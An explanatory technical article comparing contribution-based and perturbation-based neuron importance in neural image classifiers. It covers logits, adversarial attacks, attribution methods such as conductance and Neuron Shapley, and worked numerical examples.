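# Comparing contribution-based and perturbation-based neuron importance in neural classifiers

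## Neurons, class scores and the question of agreement

Neuron importance refers to several measures of how much a single unit of a neural network matters to the network's output. Two quite different ones are used for classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. Contribution-based importance is the amount a neuron adds to a class's score on a given input. Perturbation-based importance is how much a neuron's output changes when the input is altered slightly.

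Under the two definitions, the neurons that add most to a class score need not be those that react most to a perturbed input. A neuron might add a great deal to the score but barely change when the input does, or change a great deal but contribute nothing to the score. The overlap between the two groups therefore has to be measured in trained networks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness with Neuron Sensitivity*, compared the groups in image classifiers under attack and reported a large overlap.

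### From an input to a class score

A neural classifier is a stack of layers. The first layer takes in the input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel in each colour), and each later layer takes in the previous layer's outputs. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. A neuron's activation is its output on a particular input.

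A popular activation function, as *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) notes, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$$

An activation after a ReLU is never negative. For example, a neuron whose sum is 1.5 has activation 1.5, and one whose sum is −0.7 has activation 0.

Without a bend of this kind, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A single layer is too limited for images. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a one-layer classifier has to count extra brightness at a given pixel either always for "dog" or always against it, yet a photographic negative of a dog still shows a dog. The book describes a deep network as layers that build a representation of the input, followed by a last layer that acts as a linear predictor on that representation.

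Image classifiers are often convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. Zhang and colleagues treat each channel as one neuron. "Neuron" can mean a single unit of a layer or one channel of a convolutional layer, but not a single weight.

For comparing the two kinds of importance, the layer to look at is the penultimate one, the last before the class scores. Santurkar, Engstrom and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations via Adversarial Robustness*, follow the usual convention of taking its activations as the network's representation of an input, with a linear classifier on top. Write $a_i(x)$ for the activation of penultimate neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $w_{ic}$ for the weight from that neuron to class $c$. The score of class $c$ is then

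$$z_c(x)=\sum_i w_{ic}\,a_i(x)+b_c$$

where $b_c$ is a bias for the class. The score $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $w_{ic}$ is a readout weight. Every penultimate neuron has one readout weight per class, so the same activation can push one class up and another down. No ReLU follows this last step, and logits can be negative.

The penultimate layer is therefore unusually easy to analyze. A penultimate neuron affects a logit through a single multiplication, whereas an early neuron acts through many ReLUs and its effect depends on which of them are at zero.

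### Probabilities and the margin

Classifiers usually report probabilities, and they get them from the logits through the softmax function:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and that class is the prediction. It does discard the overall level. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Only differences between logits survive, and for any two classes A and B

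$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=z_A-z_B$$

The difference on the right is the margin of A over B. It is positive when the classifier scores A higher than B, negative when it scores B higher, and zero when the scores are equal.

The word "logit" can confuse readers from statistics, where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) warns that deep learning uses the word for the values that go into the softmax. In a classifier with only two classes, A and B, the statistical logit of $p_A$ is exactly the margin of A over B, because $1-p_A = p_B$.

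We work with the margin instead of the probabilities because it is a sum with one term for each penultimate neuron, plus a constant from the biases, so it makes sense to ask how much of it comes from one neuron. A probability does not divide up this way, because one neuron's effect on it depends on the contributions of all the others. Raising the margin by 1 takes the probability of A (again with two classes) from 0.50 to 0.73 if the classifier was undecided, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if the margin was already 4.

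The margin, however, has no fixed scale. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which looks for the circuits that carry out particular tasks inside language models, uses the difference between two logits. For tasks where raw logits can mislead, it also uses the difference between the two probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1 and is therefore easier to compare across prompts.

### Adversarial examples

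The perturbation in perturbation-based importance can be random noise, but most of the work relevant to the comparison uses adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes these as inputs that are almost indistinguishable from natural data but that the network classifies wrongly. An attack is a procedure for finding such an input. It is untargeted if any wrong class will do and targeted if it aims for a particular one, such as "truck" for a photograph of a cat. Both kinds must stay within an allowed range around the original input, commonly a limit on how much any single pixel may change.

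The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the classifier's loss (a number that is large when the correct class gets a low probability), then moves all the pixels a small step in those directions. After each step, it pulls any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the edge, then repeats. A targeted attack instead moves the pixels in the directions that raise the probability of a chosen class. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

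Zhang and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, in the ordinary way, with no protection against attacks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 91.1% of clean test images correctly, but only 20.6% under the weakest PGD attack in their table and 0.1% under the strongest.

Attacks are useful for studying neurons because they pair a clean input with a perturbed version that looks the same to a person. Anyone with access to the network can run both through it and see which neurons' activations changed.

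### Top-k sets and the Jaccard formula

Any measure of importance ranks the neurons in a layer by giving each one a number. Its top-k set contains the $k$ neurons with the highest numbers. Zhang and colleagues used $k=20$ and formed two such sets for each class that an attack could target, one of the neurons that contributed most and one of the neurons that were most sensitive.

To express how far two such sets $S$ and $T$ coincide they used Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

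$$J(S,T)=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

The value is 0 when the sets share no neurons and 1 when they are identical. Partial overlap gives a lower value than many readers would expect. If two sets of 20 have 15 neurons in common, they contain 25 different neurons in all, so the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6, even though each set shares three quarters of its neurons with the other. The formula ignores order within the sets, and what counts as a high value depends on how many neurons there were to choose from.

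Whether contribution-based and perturbation-based importance agree is a precise question only for a given class and input. The neurons that add most to the "cat" score on a clean photograph of a cat may differ from those that add most to the "truck" score after an attack has made the network classify the photograph as a truck. Zhang and colleagues measured contribution on the perturbed images, to the class that the attack was targeting. They therefore compared the neurons whose activations changed most during the attack with the neurons that contributed most to the wrong answer afterwards. A comparison with the neurons that contributed most to the right answer before the attack could give a different result on the same network.

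### Why agreement would matter

Lists of important neurons can serve as explanations, and Santurkar and colleagues used one to study mistakes made by networks trained to resist attacks. For a given image, they found the penultimate-layer neurons with the largest product of activation and readout weight for the predicted class, then altered the image to increase those neurons' activations. In one misclassified image, a monkey's ear turned into a dog's eye, which suggests what caused the error. Such a list comes from a single input and doesn't show how stable its neurons are. If its neurons were also the ones that small perturbations move most, the list would give some information about both why the network made its decision and how an attacker could change it.

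Repair is the other reason to check whether the two sets of neurons overlap. Zhang and colleagues tried to make classifiers more robust by training their most sensitive neurons to respond similarly to a clean image and its adversarial version. This can only work if the class scores depend on those neurons. In the penultimate layer, steadying a neuron whose readout weights are all close to zero would leave every prediction unchanged, however much its activation had varied before. Overlap between the two sets gives some reassurance that the repair targets the right neurons, but it also calls for care, because a neuron that adds a lot to wrong answers under attack may add a lot to right answers on clean images.

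### A six-neuron example

An invented penultimate layer with six neurons is enough to show how the quantities are related, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. The classifier has two classes, A and B, and no biases. The table gives each neuron's readout weights, its activation on a clean input, and its activation on a perturbed version of that input.

| Neuron | Readout weight to A | Readout weight to B | Activation, clean | Activation, perturbed |
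|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Each logit is the sum, over the six neurons, of readout weight times activation. On the clean input this gives

$$z_A = 2.00+1.20+0.30-0.04-0.05+0 = 3.41$$
$$z_B = -1.00+0.15+0.30+0.18+0.12+0 = -0.25$$

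and on the perturbed input

$$z_A = 1.20+1.12+0.30-0.24-0.75+0 = 1.63$$
$$z_B = -0.60+0.14+0.30+1.08+1.80+0 = 2.72$$

The prediction flips from A to B. The margin of A over B falls from 3.66 to −1.09, so the softmax probability of A falls from about 97% to about 25%. With only two classes, an untargeted attack on this input would be the same as a targeted attack aimed at B.

The readout weights are the same in both calculations because this kind of attack changes only the input. The whole drop of 4.75 in the margin must therefore come from the changed activations in the last column.

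## Contribution: what a neuron adds to a class score

A logit is a sum with one term for each penultimate neuron, and a neuron's direct contribution is its own term. For neuron $i$, class $c$ and input $x$,

$$C_{ic}(x)=w_{ic}\,a_i(x)$$

which is readout weight times activation. Together with the class's bias, these terms add up exactly to the logit. Zhang and colleagues used this definition. Their VGG-16 suits it well: five rounds of pooling shrink a 32-by-32 photograph to a single point, so each channel of the last pooling layer holds one number instead of a grid.

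The table below gives each neuron's contributions in the six-neuron example. The last column gives the neuron's contribution to the margin of B over A, which is its contribution to B minus its contribution to A.

| Neuron | To A, clean | To B, clean | To A, perturbed | To B, perturbed | To margin of B over A, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.20 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 0.14 | −0.98 |
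| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.04 | 0.18 | −0.24 | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.75 | 1.80 | 2.55 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.41 | −0.25 | 1.63 | 2.72 | 1.09 |

The top three contributors to A on the clean input are neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the top three to B on the perturbed input are neurons 5, 4 and 3. Each list explains the classifier's prediction for that input. The lists share only neuron 3, which adds 0.30 to each class score and so does not affect which class scores higher.

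### Choices that change the ranking

Which neurons contribute most depends on the class and the input. In the example, the top three neurons for class A are the same before and after the perturbation, even though the prediction flips. For class B, the top three change from neurons 3, 4 and 2 to neurons 5, 4 and 3, with neuron 5 rising from fourth place to first. Zhang and colleagues use the target class and the attacked image, and therefore favour neurons that the attack has just switched on.

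The ranking also depends on whether neurons are ranked by their contribution to the logit or to the margin. Neuron 3 is among the top three for B's logit but contributes nothing to the margin. Adding the same number to both of a neuron's readout weights changes its contribution to each logit without changing any prediction, which is a good reason to distrust contributions to a single logit. With more than two classes, there is a different margin for each rival class, so the analyst has to choose a rival. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, avoided this choice by subtracting a neuron's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each one. A neuron that adds equally to every logit then scores zero. With two classes, the score is exactly half the contribution to the margin, so both give the same ranking.

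Ranking contributions by absolute value includes neurons that lowered the score as well as those that raised it. On the perturbed input, the top three contributors to B's logit by absolute value are neurons 5, 4 and 1, with neuron 1 included because it subtracts 0.60. For the margin, they are neurons 5, 1 and 4. Zhang and colleagues used a signed ranking, which picks out the neurons that raised the score. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, so the sign of a penultimate neuron's contribution to a given logit is always the sign of its readout weight. Such a neuron can't raise the "cat" logit on one photograph and lower it on another, because only the size of its contribution can change.

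Finally, contribution belongs to a single image, and a comparison over a whole class needs one ranking for thousands of images. The obvious method is to take the mean. Since the readout weight is the same for every image, the mean contribution over $N$ images is just

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_{ic}\,a_i(x_n)=w_{ic}\,\bar a_i$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's mean activation. A few images with very large activations can dominate this.

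Zhang and colleagues held a weighted vote instead. On each attacked image, the neuron with the largest contribution receives $k$ votes, the next receives $k-1$, and so on down to 1. Writing $r_i(x_n)$ for the neuron's rank on image $n$, its total is

$$\mathrm{votes}_i=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\;k+1-r_i(x_n)\bigr)$$

The 20 neurons with the most votes form the set for the class. They used $k=20$ for the individual images as well.

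The vote gives every image equal weight, but it discards the sizes of the contributions and everything below rank $k$. With $k = 20$, a neuron that always ranks twentieth gets as many votes as one that ranks first on 5% of the images and outside the top 20 on the rest. A neuron that always ranks twenty-first gets no votes, however close its contributions are to the twentieth-largest.

An appendix to the paper describes the 20 neurons as ranked "by sensitivity" when they receive votes. This is probably a slip, since the equations in the main text rank them by contribution. If the appendix were correct, the contribution ranking would already depend on sensitivity, and some of the overlap between the two sets would result from the method itself.

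### Contribution in deeper layers

A neuron in an earlier layer has no readout weight. Several methods extend contribution to such neurons, but their definitions of how much a neuron adds differ when the rest of the network is nonlinear.

The simplest is activation times gradient. For a neuron with activation $h_j$,

$$G_j=h_j\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_j}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes with the neuron's activation when the other neurons in the layer are held fixed. Multiplying the gradient by the activation assumes that this rate stays constant as the activation falls to zero. This assumption holds in the penultimate layer, where the gradient is the readout weight and $G_j$ is the direct contribution, but it can be badly wrong in other layers.

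Suppose two neurons, both with activation 1, feed into an output equal to $\min(h_1+h_2,\,1)$. Their sum is 2, which is above the cap, so a small change in either neuron has no effect on the output. This is called saturation. The gradients are zero, so both neurons score zero, even though removing both would lower the output from 1 to 0.

The product of activation and gradient can also exceed the neuron's actual contribution. If a neuron with activation 1.1 feeds into $\max(h-1,\,0)$, the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the neuron's score is 1.1.

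Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, raised both problems and proposed conductance as a remedy. It builds on integrated gradients, an earlier method for scoring the pixels of an input. The calculation begins with a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and fades in the real image along a straight line. At each step it multiplies the current gradient by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, and it adds up the products. If $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input,

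$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues originally wrote this as a sum over all input pixels. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that it equals the shorter form above, which ordinary gradient software can compute.

In the saturated pair, both activations rise from 0 to 1 together, and the output rises with them until it reaches the cap halfway. Each neuron therefore gets 0.5, and the two scores sum to the output. In general, the conductances of all the neurons in a layer sum to the difference between the logit on the real input and the logit on the baseline, which is not guaranteed for activation times gradient.

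The drawback is that conductance depends on the baseline and on half-faded images unlike any in the training data. A penultimate neuron's conductance is its readout weight times the difference between its activations on the input and on the baseline. If neuron 3 in the example also had an activation of 3.0 on a black baseline image, its conductance would be zero for both classes, though it directly contributes 0.30 to each.

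Conductance is also slower. Shrikumar and colleagues timed it on a small classifier of handwritten digits. With ten steps per image, it took 564 seconds, against 14 seconds for the gradient times the difference from baseline, though they noted that better batching would narrow the gap. They then reset the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from their baseline activations and checked how well the summed scores predicted the change in the output. The two methods had almost the same average error in both convolutional layers (457.9 and 457.3 in the first, 255.5 and 255.3 in the second). Conductance was therefore not meaningfully more accurate on this network, but they warned that, because of saturation, the same might not hold for others.

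Neuron Shapley, from Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, takes a different approach. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all neurons and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the neurons in $S$ work normally and the rest stay fixed at their average outputs. Neuron $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

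The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is the average improvement from switching it on, if all the neurons are switched on one by one in a random order. In the saturated pair, with zero in place of the average outputs, the first neuron switched on raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again has a Shapley value of 0.5.

The Shapley value is the only way to divide performance among neurons that gives nothing to a neuron that never affects it, gives equal shares to interchangeable neurons, and, when two performance measures are added, gives each neuron the sum of its shares under the two measures. The performance measure $V$ can be any measurable quantity, including accuracy, fairness between groups, or an attacker's success rate.

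The formula covers every subset of the neurons, and a real network has too many subsets to evaluate. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled random orders, stopped following an order once the network's performance had collapsed, and used most of their samples on neurons whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, this still took about 45 million forward passes, or 21 hours on 100 machines. Conductance took 19 hours on the same machines.

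Fixing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values at their average outputs cut the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and fixing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while fixing 20 random filters had no effect. About twice as many filters chosen by conductance were needed for a similar drop. The comparison somewhat favors Shapley values, because Ghorbani and Zou computed them from accuracy under this same kind of ablation, whereas conductance measures contributions to a score on individual images.

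The table compares the methods. For the penultimate layer, it uses the logit as the quantity to explain, including for Neuron Shapley. Each neuron then adds the same amount to the logit regardless of the order in which neurons are switched on, so its Shapley value is also a simple product.

| Method | Penultimate neuron | Each neuron of the saturated pair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | $w_{ic}\,a_i$ | 0 | One forward and one backward pass per image |
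| Conductance | $w_{ic}\,(a_i-\text{baseline activation})$ | 0.5 | The same, repeated for every step |
| Neuron Shapley | $w_{ic}\,(a_i-\text{mean activation})$ | 0.5 | A forward pass for every neuron switched, over many random orders |
| Ablation to zero, one neuron at a time | $w_{ic}\,a_i$ | 0 | One forward pass per neuron |

In the penultimate layer, then, the methods differ only in what they subtract from the activation. A neuron with a high but nearly constant activation ranks high if the method subtracts nothing and low if it subtracts the mean. This choice could greatly affect a comparison with sensitivity, since a constant neuron is by definition insensitive.

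### Contributions throughout ResNet-50

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) computed hidden-unit contributions in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For blocks throughout the network, they calculated integrated gradients with ten steps, then summed them over each channel's grid to get one number per channel. All 16 layers took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

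They explained only the largest logit on each image, because separate contributions to every class would have multiplied the data by 1,000. They also tried explaining the margin between the two highest-scoring classes and found that contributions to it were about as concentrated in a few channels as contributions to the top logit.

Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every depth, so many channels that respond strongly to an image do little for the prediction. This concentration increased towards the output. In early layers, a channel that added a lot to the class score at some places in the image also tended to subtract a lot at others, but this tendency weakened in later layers. Summing a channel's contributions into one net figure therefore loses more information in early layers, where large positive and negative parts are more likely to cancel.

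To find channels that act together, Melander and colleagues trained a second network to rebuild the contributions from a small number of recurring patterns. They then switched off the leading channels of the pattern most closely related to a class. They had to switch off fewer channels to stop the classifier from recognizing the class than when they took the patterns from activations. For "black widow", switching off the leading 2% of channels in the two best-matching patterns greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

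### Activation size and ablation effect

A neuron can have a large activation but a small contribution. On the perturbed input in the example, neurons 3 and 6 are the most active, with activations of 3.0 and 2.8, but neither affects the margin.

Dhamdhere and colleagues measured how much activation and contribution differ in real networks. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they ablated the ten filters that each measure ranked highest in an Inception network, one at a time, and recorded how far the top logit fell. They ran a similar test on a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the drop, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Internal influence is an earlier measure that averages the gradient along the path from the baseline but leaves out the neuron's activation.

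| Measure | Image network | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation is almost useless here, partly because it doesn't show whether a neuron raises or lowers the score. Activation times gradient ranks first, but this means less than it appears to because the test favours that measure. Dhamdhere and colleagues pointed out that removing one neuron at a time is nearly the same calculation as taking a gradient. Both the removal test and activation times gradient would give zero to each neuron in a saturated pair.

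They also ran a test that does not depend on ablation. They used each measure to choose a few filters, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone to tell five classes apart. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% for filters chosen by conductance, 57% for those chosen by activation times gradient and 47% for those chosen by activation.

Melander and colleagues found that activation can be a misleading measure of a unit's support for a class in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. In the deeper half of the network, removing the units most active for a class harmed other classes more than that class. They suggest that some of these units represent a class while working against it, much as inhibitory neurons do in the brain.

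The effect of ablation depends on what the experimenter measures. In the penultimate layer, setting a neuron to zero lowers the logit by exactly the neuron's contribution, but it may not change the prediction. In the example, neuron 1 contributes 3.00 of the 3.66 margin on the clean input, more than any other neuron, yet the classifier still predicts A without it. On the perturbed input, B leads by only 1.09, so removing either neuron 4 or neuron 5 would restore the correct prediction. Accuracy changes only when a wrong prediction becomes right or a right one becomes wrong, so removing a neuron that contributes heavily to thousands of confident predictions can hardly affect it.

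### Weight size

People who prune networks often remove the smallest weights, assuming they matter least. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* Despite the title, they studied individual weights, the connections between neurons. They ranked all the weights in a network by absolute value, then set each one to zero in turn and ranked them again by how much accuracy fell. The top 10% of the two rankings overlapped by about 25% at most.

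Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so size carries some information, though not much. These figures may understate the relationship. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network changes its accuracy by little more than noise. A ranking based on such noisy measurements will overlap poorly with any other ranking.

Changing many weights at once gave a clearer result. Adding a fixed amount to the largest 10% of weights in a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. Large weights evidently matter as a group, even if size is a poor guide to which individual weights matter. None of these results tests contribution directly, because a weight's size doesn't indicate the activation it multiplies.

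Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, provides an example at the level of whole neurons. Konda trained a small transformer to decide whether an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, has rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). The input is 128 numbers based on counts of the curve's points modulo primes, and the network is over 99% accurate. Each of the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer affects the difference between the two logits (the margin) through a fixed effective weight, which acts as a readout weight for the margin.

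Konda compared two ways of finding important neurons. One took the $k$ neurons with the largest effective weights and added up their contributions to the margin. The other took the $k$ neurons whose activations best separated curves of the two ranks, and trained a probe (a simple classifier) on them. Konda evaluated both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen curve of one rank scores higher than a randomly chosen curve of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

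Using only the one to five neurons with the largest weights gave scores between 0.501 and 0.507, which is close to chance. Adding a sixth neuron, N199, raised the score to 0.883. With 20 neurons, the largest weights gave 0.956 and the probe gave 0.992, and the two methods converged only at about 200 neurons. None of the ten neurons with the largest weights were among the 100 that best separated the curves.

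The gap at 20 neurons could come from the probe's different set of neurons, the weights it learned for combining them, or both. The near-chance scores at small $k$ are more informative because they show that a neuron can have one of the largest weights in the layer and still barely help distinguish one input from another. Ranking by contribution would take the neuron's activation into account, but a neuron with a large, constant activation could still rank near the top.

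In the same network, contribution misses neurons that influence the prediction by being inactive. Over the 20 neurons that best separate the curves, the average contributions add up to 9.71 in favour of rank 0 on rank-0 curves. On rank-1 curves they still favour rank 0, but only by 1.19. The network predicts rank 1 because the neurons that favour rank 0 are mostly inactive. A neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing, so a list of the top contributors to "rank 1" would omit these neurons.

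## Sensitivity: how a neuron responds to a changed input

Sensitivity is the average size of the change in a neuron's activation when the input changes. Measuring it requires two versions of each input, whereas measuring contribution requires only one, and it does not use the readout weights. If an attack reduces a neuron's activation to zero, the neuron drops out of any list of top contributors, but it may still be one of the most sensitive in its layer.

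### The average change in activation

Zhang and colleagues pair each of $N$ clean images $x_n$ with an adversarial version $x'_n$. The sensitivity of neuron $i$ is then

$$\sigma_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d_i}\,\lVert a_i(x_n)-a_i(x'_n)\rVert_1$$

A channel's output is a grid of $d_i$ numbers. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two grids at each position. Dividing by $d_i$ gives the average difference per position. All the channels in a layer have grids of the same size, so the division affects comparisons between layers but not the ranking of channels within a layer.

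The six-neuron example has only one pair of inputs, so a neuron's sensitivity is the absolute difference between its two activations. The last column of the table shows this difference divided by the clean activation, a variant discussed below.

| Neuron | Activation, clean | Activation, perturbed | Sensitivity | Sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
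| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The top three are neurons 6, 5 and 4. Neuron 6 ranks first even though its jump from 1.0 to 2.8 had no effect on the prediction, because both its readout weights are zero. Neuron 1 ranks only fourth, but its fall of 0.8 reduced the margin of A over B by 1.20, about a quarter of the total drop.

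*DeepCloak* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) computed almost the same score for the penultimate layer before Zhang and colleagues presented neuron sensitivity as a new concept. Gao and colleagues added up the changes instead of averaging them, which gives the same ranking. But they interpreted the score in nearly the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues hold that the most sensitive neurons contribute most to predictions under attack, while Gao and colleagues called these neurons "unnecessary". They reasoned that an attack barely changes the features that matter for the task, and so must work through features the network could do without.

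To test this, they masked the most sensitive neurons by setting them to zero, then attacked the network with a one-step method that is weaker than PGD. In a 164-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, masking 1% of the 256 penultimate neurons, or about three of them, raised accuracy on adversarial images from 29.6% to 39.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 94.3% to 93.7%. Masking 2% raised adversarial accuracy to 42.3% but cut clean accuracy to 91.3%, and masking more brought no further gain. In a VGG network, masking 10% of 512 neurons had little effect, raising adversarial accuracy from 23.6% to 26.3% and lowering clean accuracy from 93.6% to 93.4%.

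"Unnecessary" describes the sensitive neurons in the VGG network fairly well, though a neuron can also be dispensable because others duplicate it. The word fits those in the residual network less well, since losing about five of them lowered clean accuracy by three percentage points.

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, call the same average absolute change "vulnerability". They add it to the training loss so that the network learns to keep it small, and they prune the neurons with the largest distortions. As they point out, pruning a neuron reduces its vulnerability to zero. A low score can therefore mean either that a neuron responds steadily or that it doesn't respond at all.

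In most networks a few neurons account for much of the change. Zhang and colleagues found a clear gap between the top 10% of neurons and the rest in VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-18. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied the score to networks that take graphs as input and found that attacks affect only a small portion of the neurons. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) found skewed values under ordinary image augmentations rather than attacks. This skew supports using top-$k$ sets, because the choice of $k$ matters less when a few neurons score well above the others.

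*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao et al., 2021) uses neuron sensitivity as one of 23 measures for comparing whole models. It averages sensitivity over each layer, which shows where in a network the disturbance grows but not which neurons are affected.

### Change relative to the clean activation

Activations differ in size from layer to layer, so Zhang and colleagues also define a sensitivity ratio, which divides each change by the size of the clean activation:

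$$\rho_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert a_i(x_n)-a_i(x'_n)\rVert_1}{\lVert a_i(x_n)\rVert_1}$$

In the example, the top three neurons stay the same but change order. Neuron 5 now leads with 14 because its clean activation was only 0.1. Neuron 4 follows with 5, then neuron 6 with 1.8. The ratio is undefined when a neuron's clean activation is zero, which is common after a ReLU. The ratio is therefore better for comparing layers, as Zhang and colleagues did, than for ranking neurons.

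The table gives their ratios for the last four convolutional layers of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under untargeted PGD. Attack strength is the maximum change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The adversarially trained network learned from an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

| Layer | Ordinary, strength 1 | Ordinary, strength 8 | Adversarially trained, strength 1 | Adversarially trained, strength 8 |
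|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| ReLU10 | 2.14 | 9.96 | 0.57 | 2.52 |
| conv11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| ReLU11 | 4.26 | 9.12 | 0.68 | 3.22 |
| conv12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| ReLU12 | 5.43 | 20.59 | 0.48 | 4.05 |
| conv13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| ReLU13 | 7.36 | 15.83 | 0.82 | 8.24 |

In layer conv10 of the ordinary network, an attack of strength 8 changed activations by 1.18 times their clean size on average. Adversarial training reduced this to 0.42 and lowered all the other entries too.

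These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The adversarially trained VGG-16 classified only 37.2% of images correctly at strength 8. By 2021, Guo and colleagues had reported 55.5% under PGD for a ResNet-18 trained with a newer form of adversarial training, so 0.42 is unlikely to be typical of later robust networks.

The ratios are far higher after each ReLU than before it, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that ReLU layers amplify the error. This is true only of the error relative to the clean activation. A ReLU can't enlarge the change itself, because $\max(0,a)$ and $\max(0,b)$ are never further apart than $a$ and $b$, but it can raise the ratio by shrinking the clean activation by a larger factor than the change.

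Suppose a channel has a 2-by-2 grid whose values before the ReLU are −1.0, −0.8, −1.2 and 0.1, and an attack raises each of them by 0.5. The total change is 2.0 and the total clean size is 3.1, so the ratio is 0.65. The ReLU sets the first three values to zero both with and without the attack, which leaves a change of 0.5, a clean size of 0.1 and a ratio of 5. Such small denominators may also explain why the ordinary network's figures for ReLU12 vary between 17 and 21 from strength 2 upwards instead of rising steadily.

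### The direction of the change

Sensitivity gives the same score to a neuron whose activation an attack raises as to one whose activation it lowers by the same amount. In the example, neuron 5's activation rose and neuron 1's fell, and both changes helped class B.

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) ran PGD against five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and averaged the signed change in activation over the neurons most important to each class. When an attack succeeded, activations fell in the neurons for the correct class, rose in those for the class that replaced it, and changed little in the rest. When an attack failed, activations fell everywhere. Sensitivity also counts this general fall, so the ranking may partly reflect failed attacks, which are common in a robust network.

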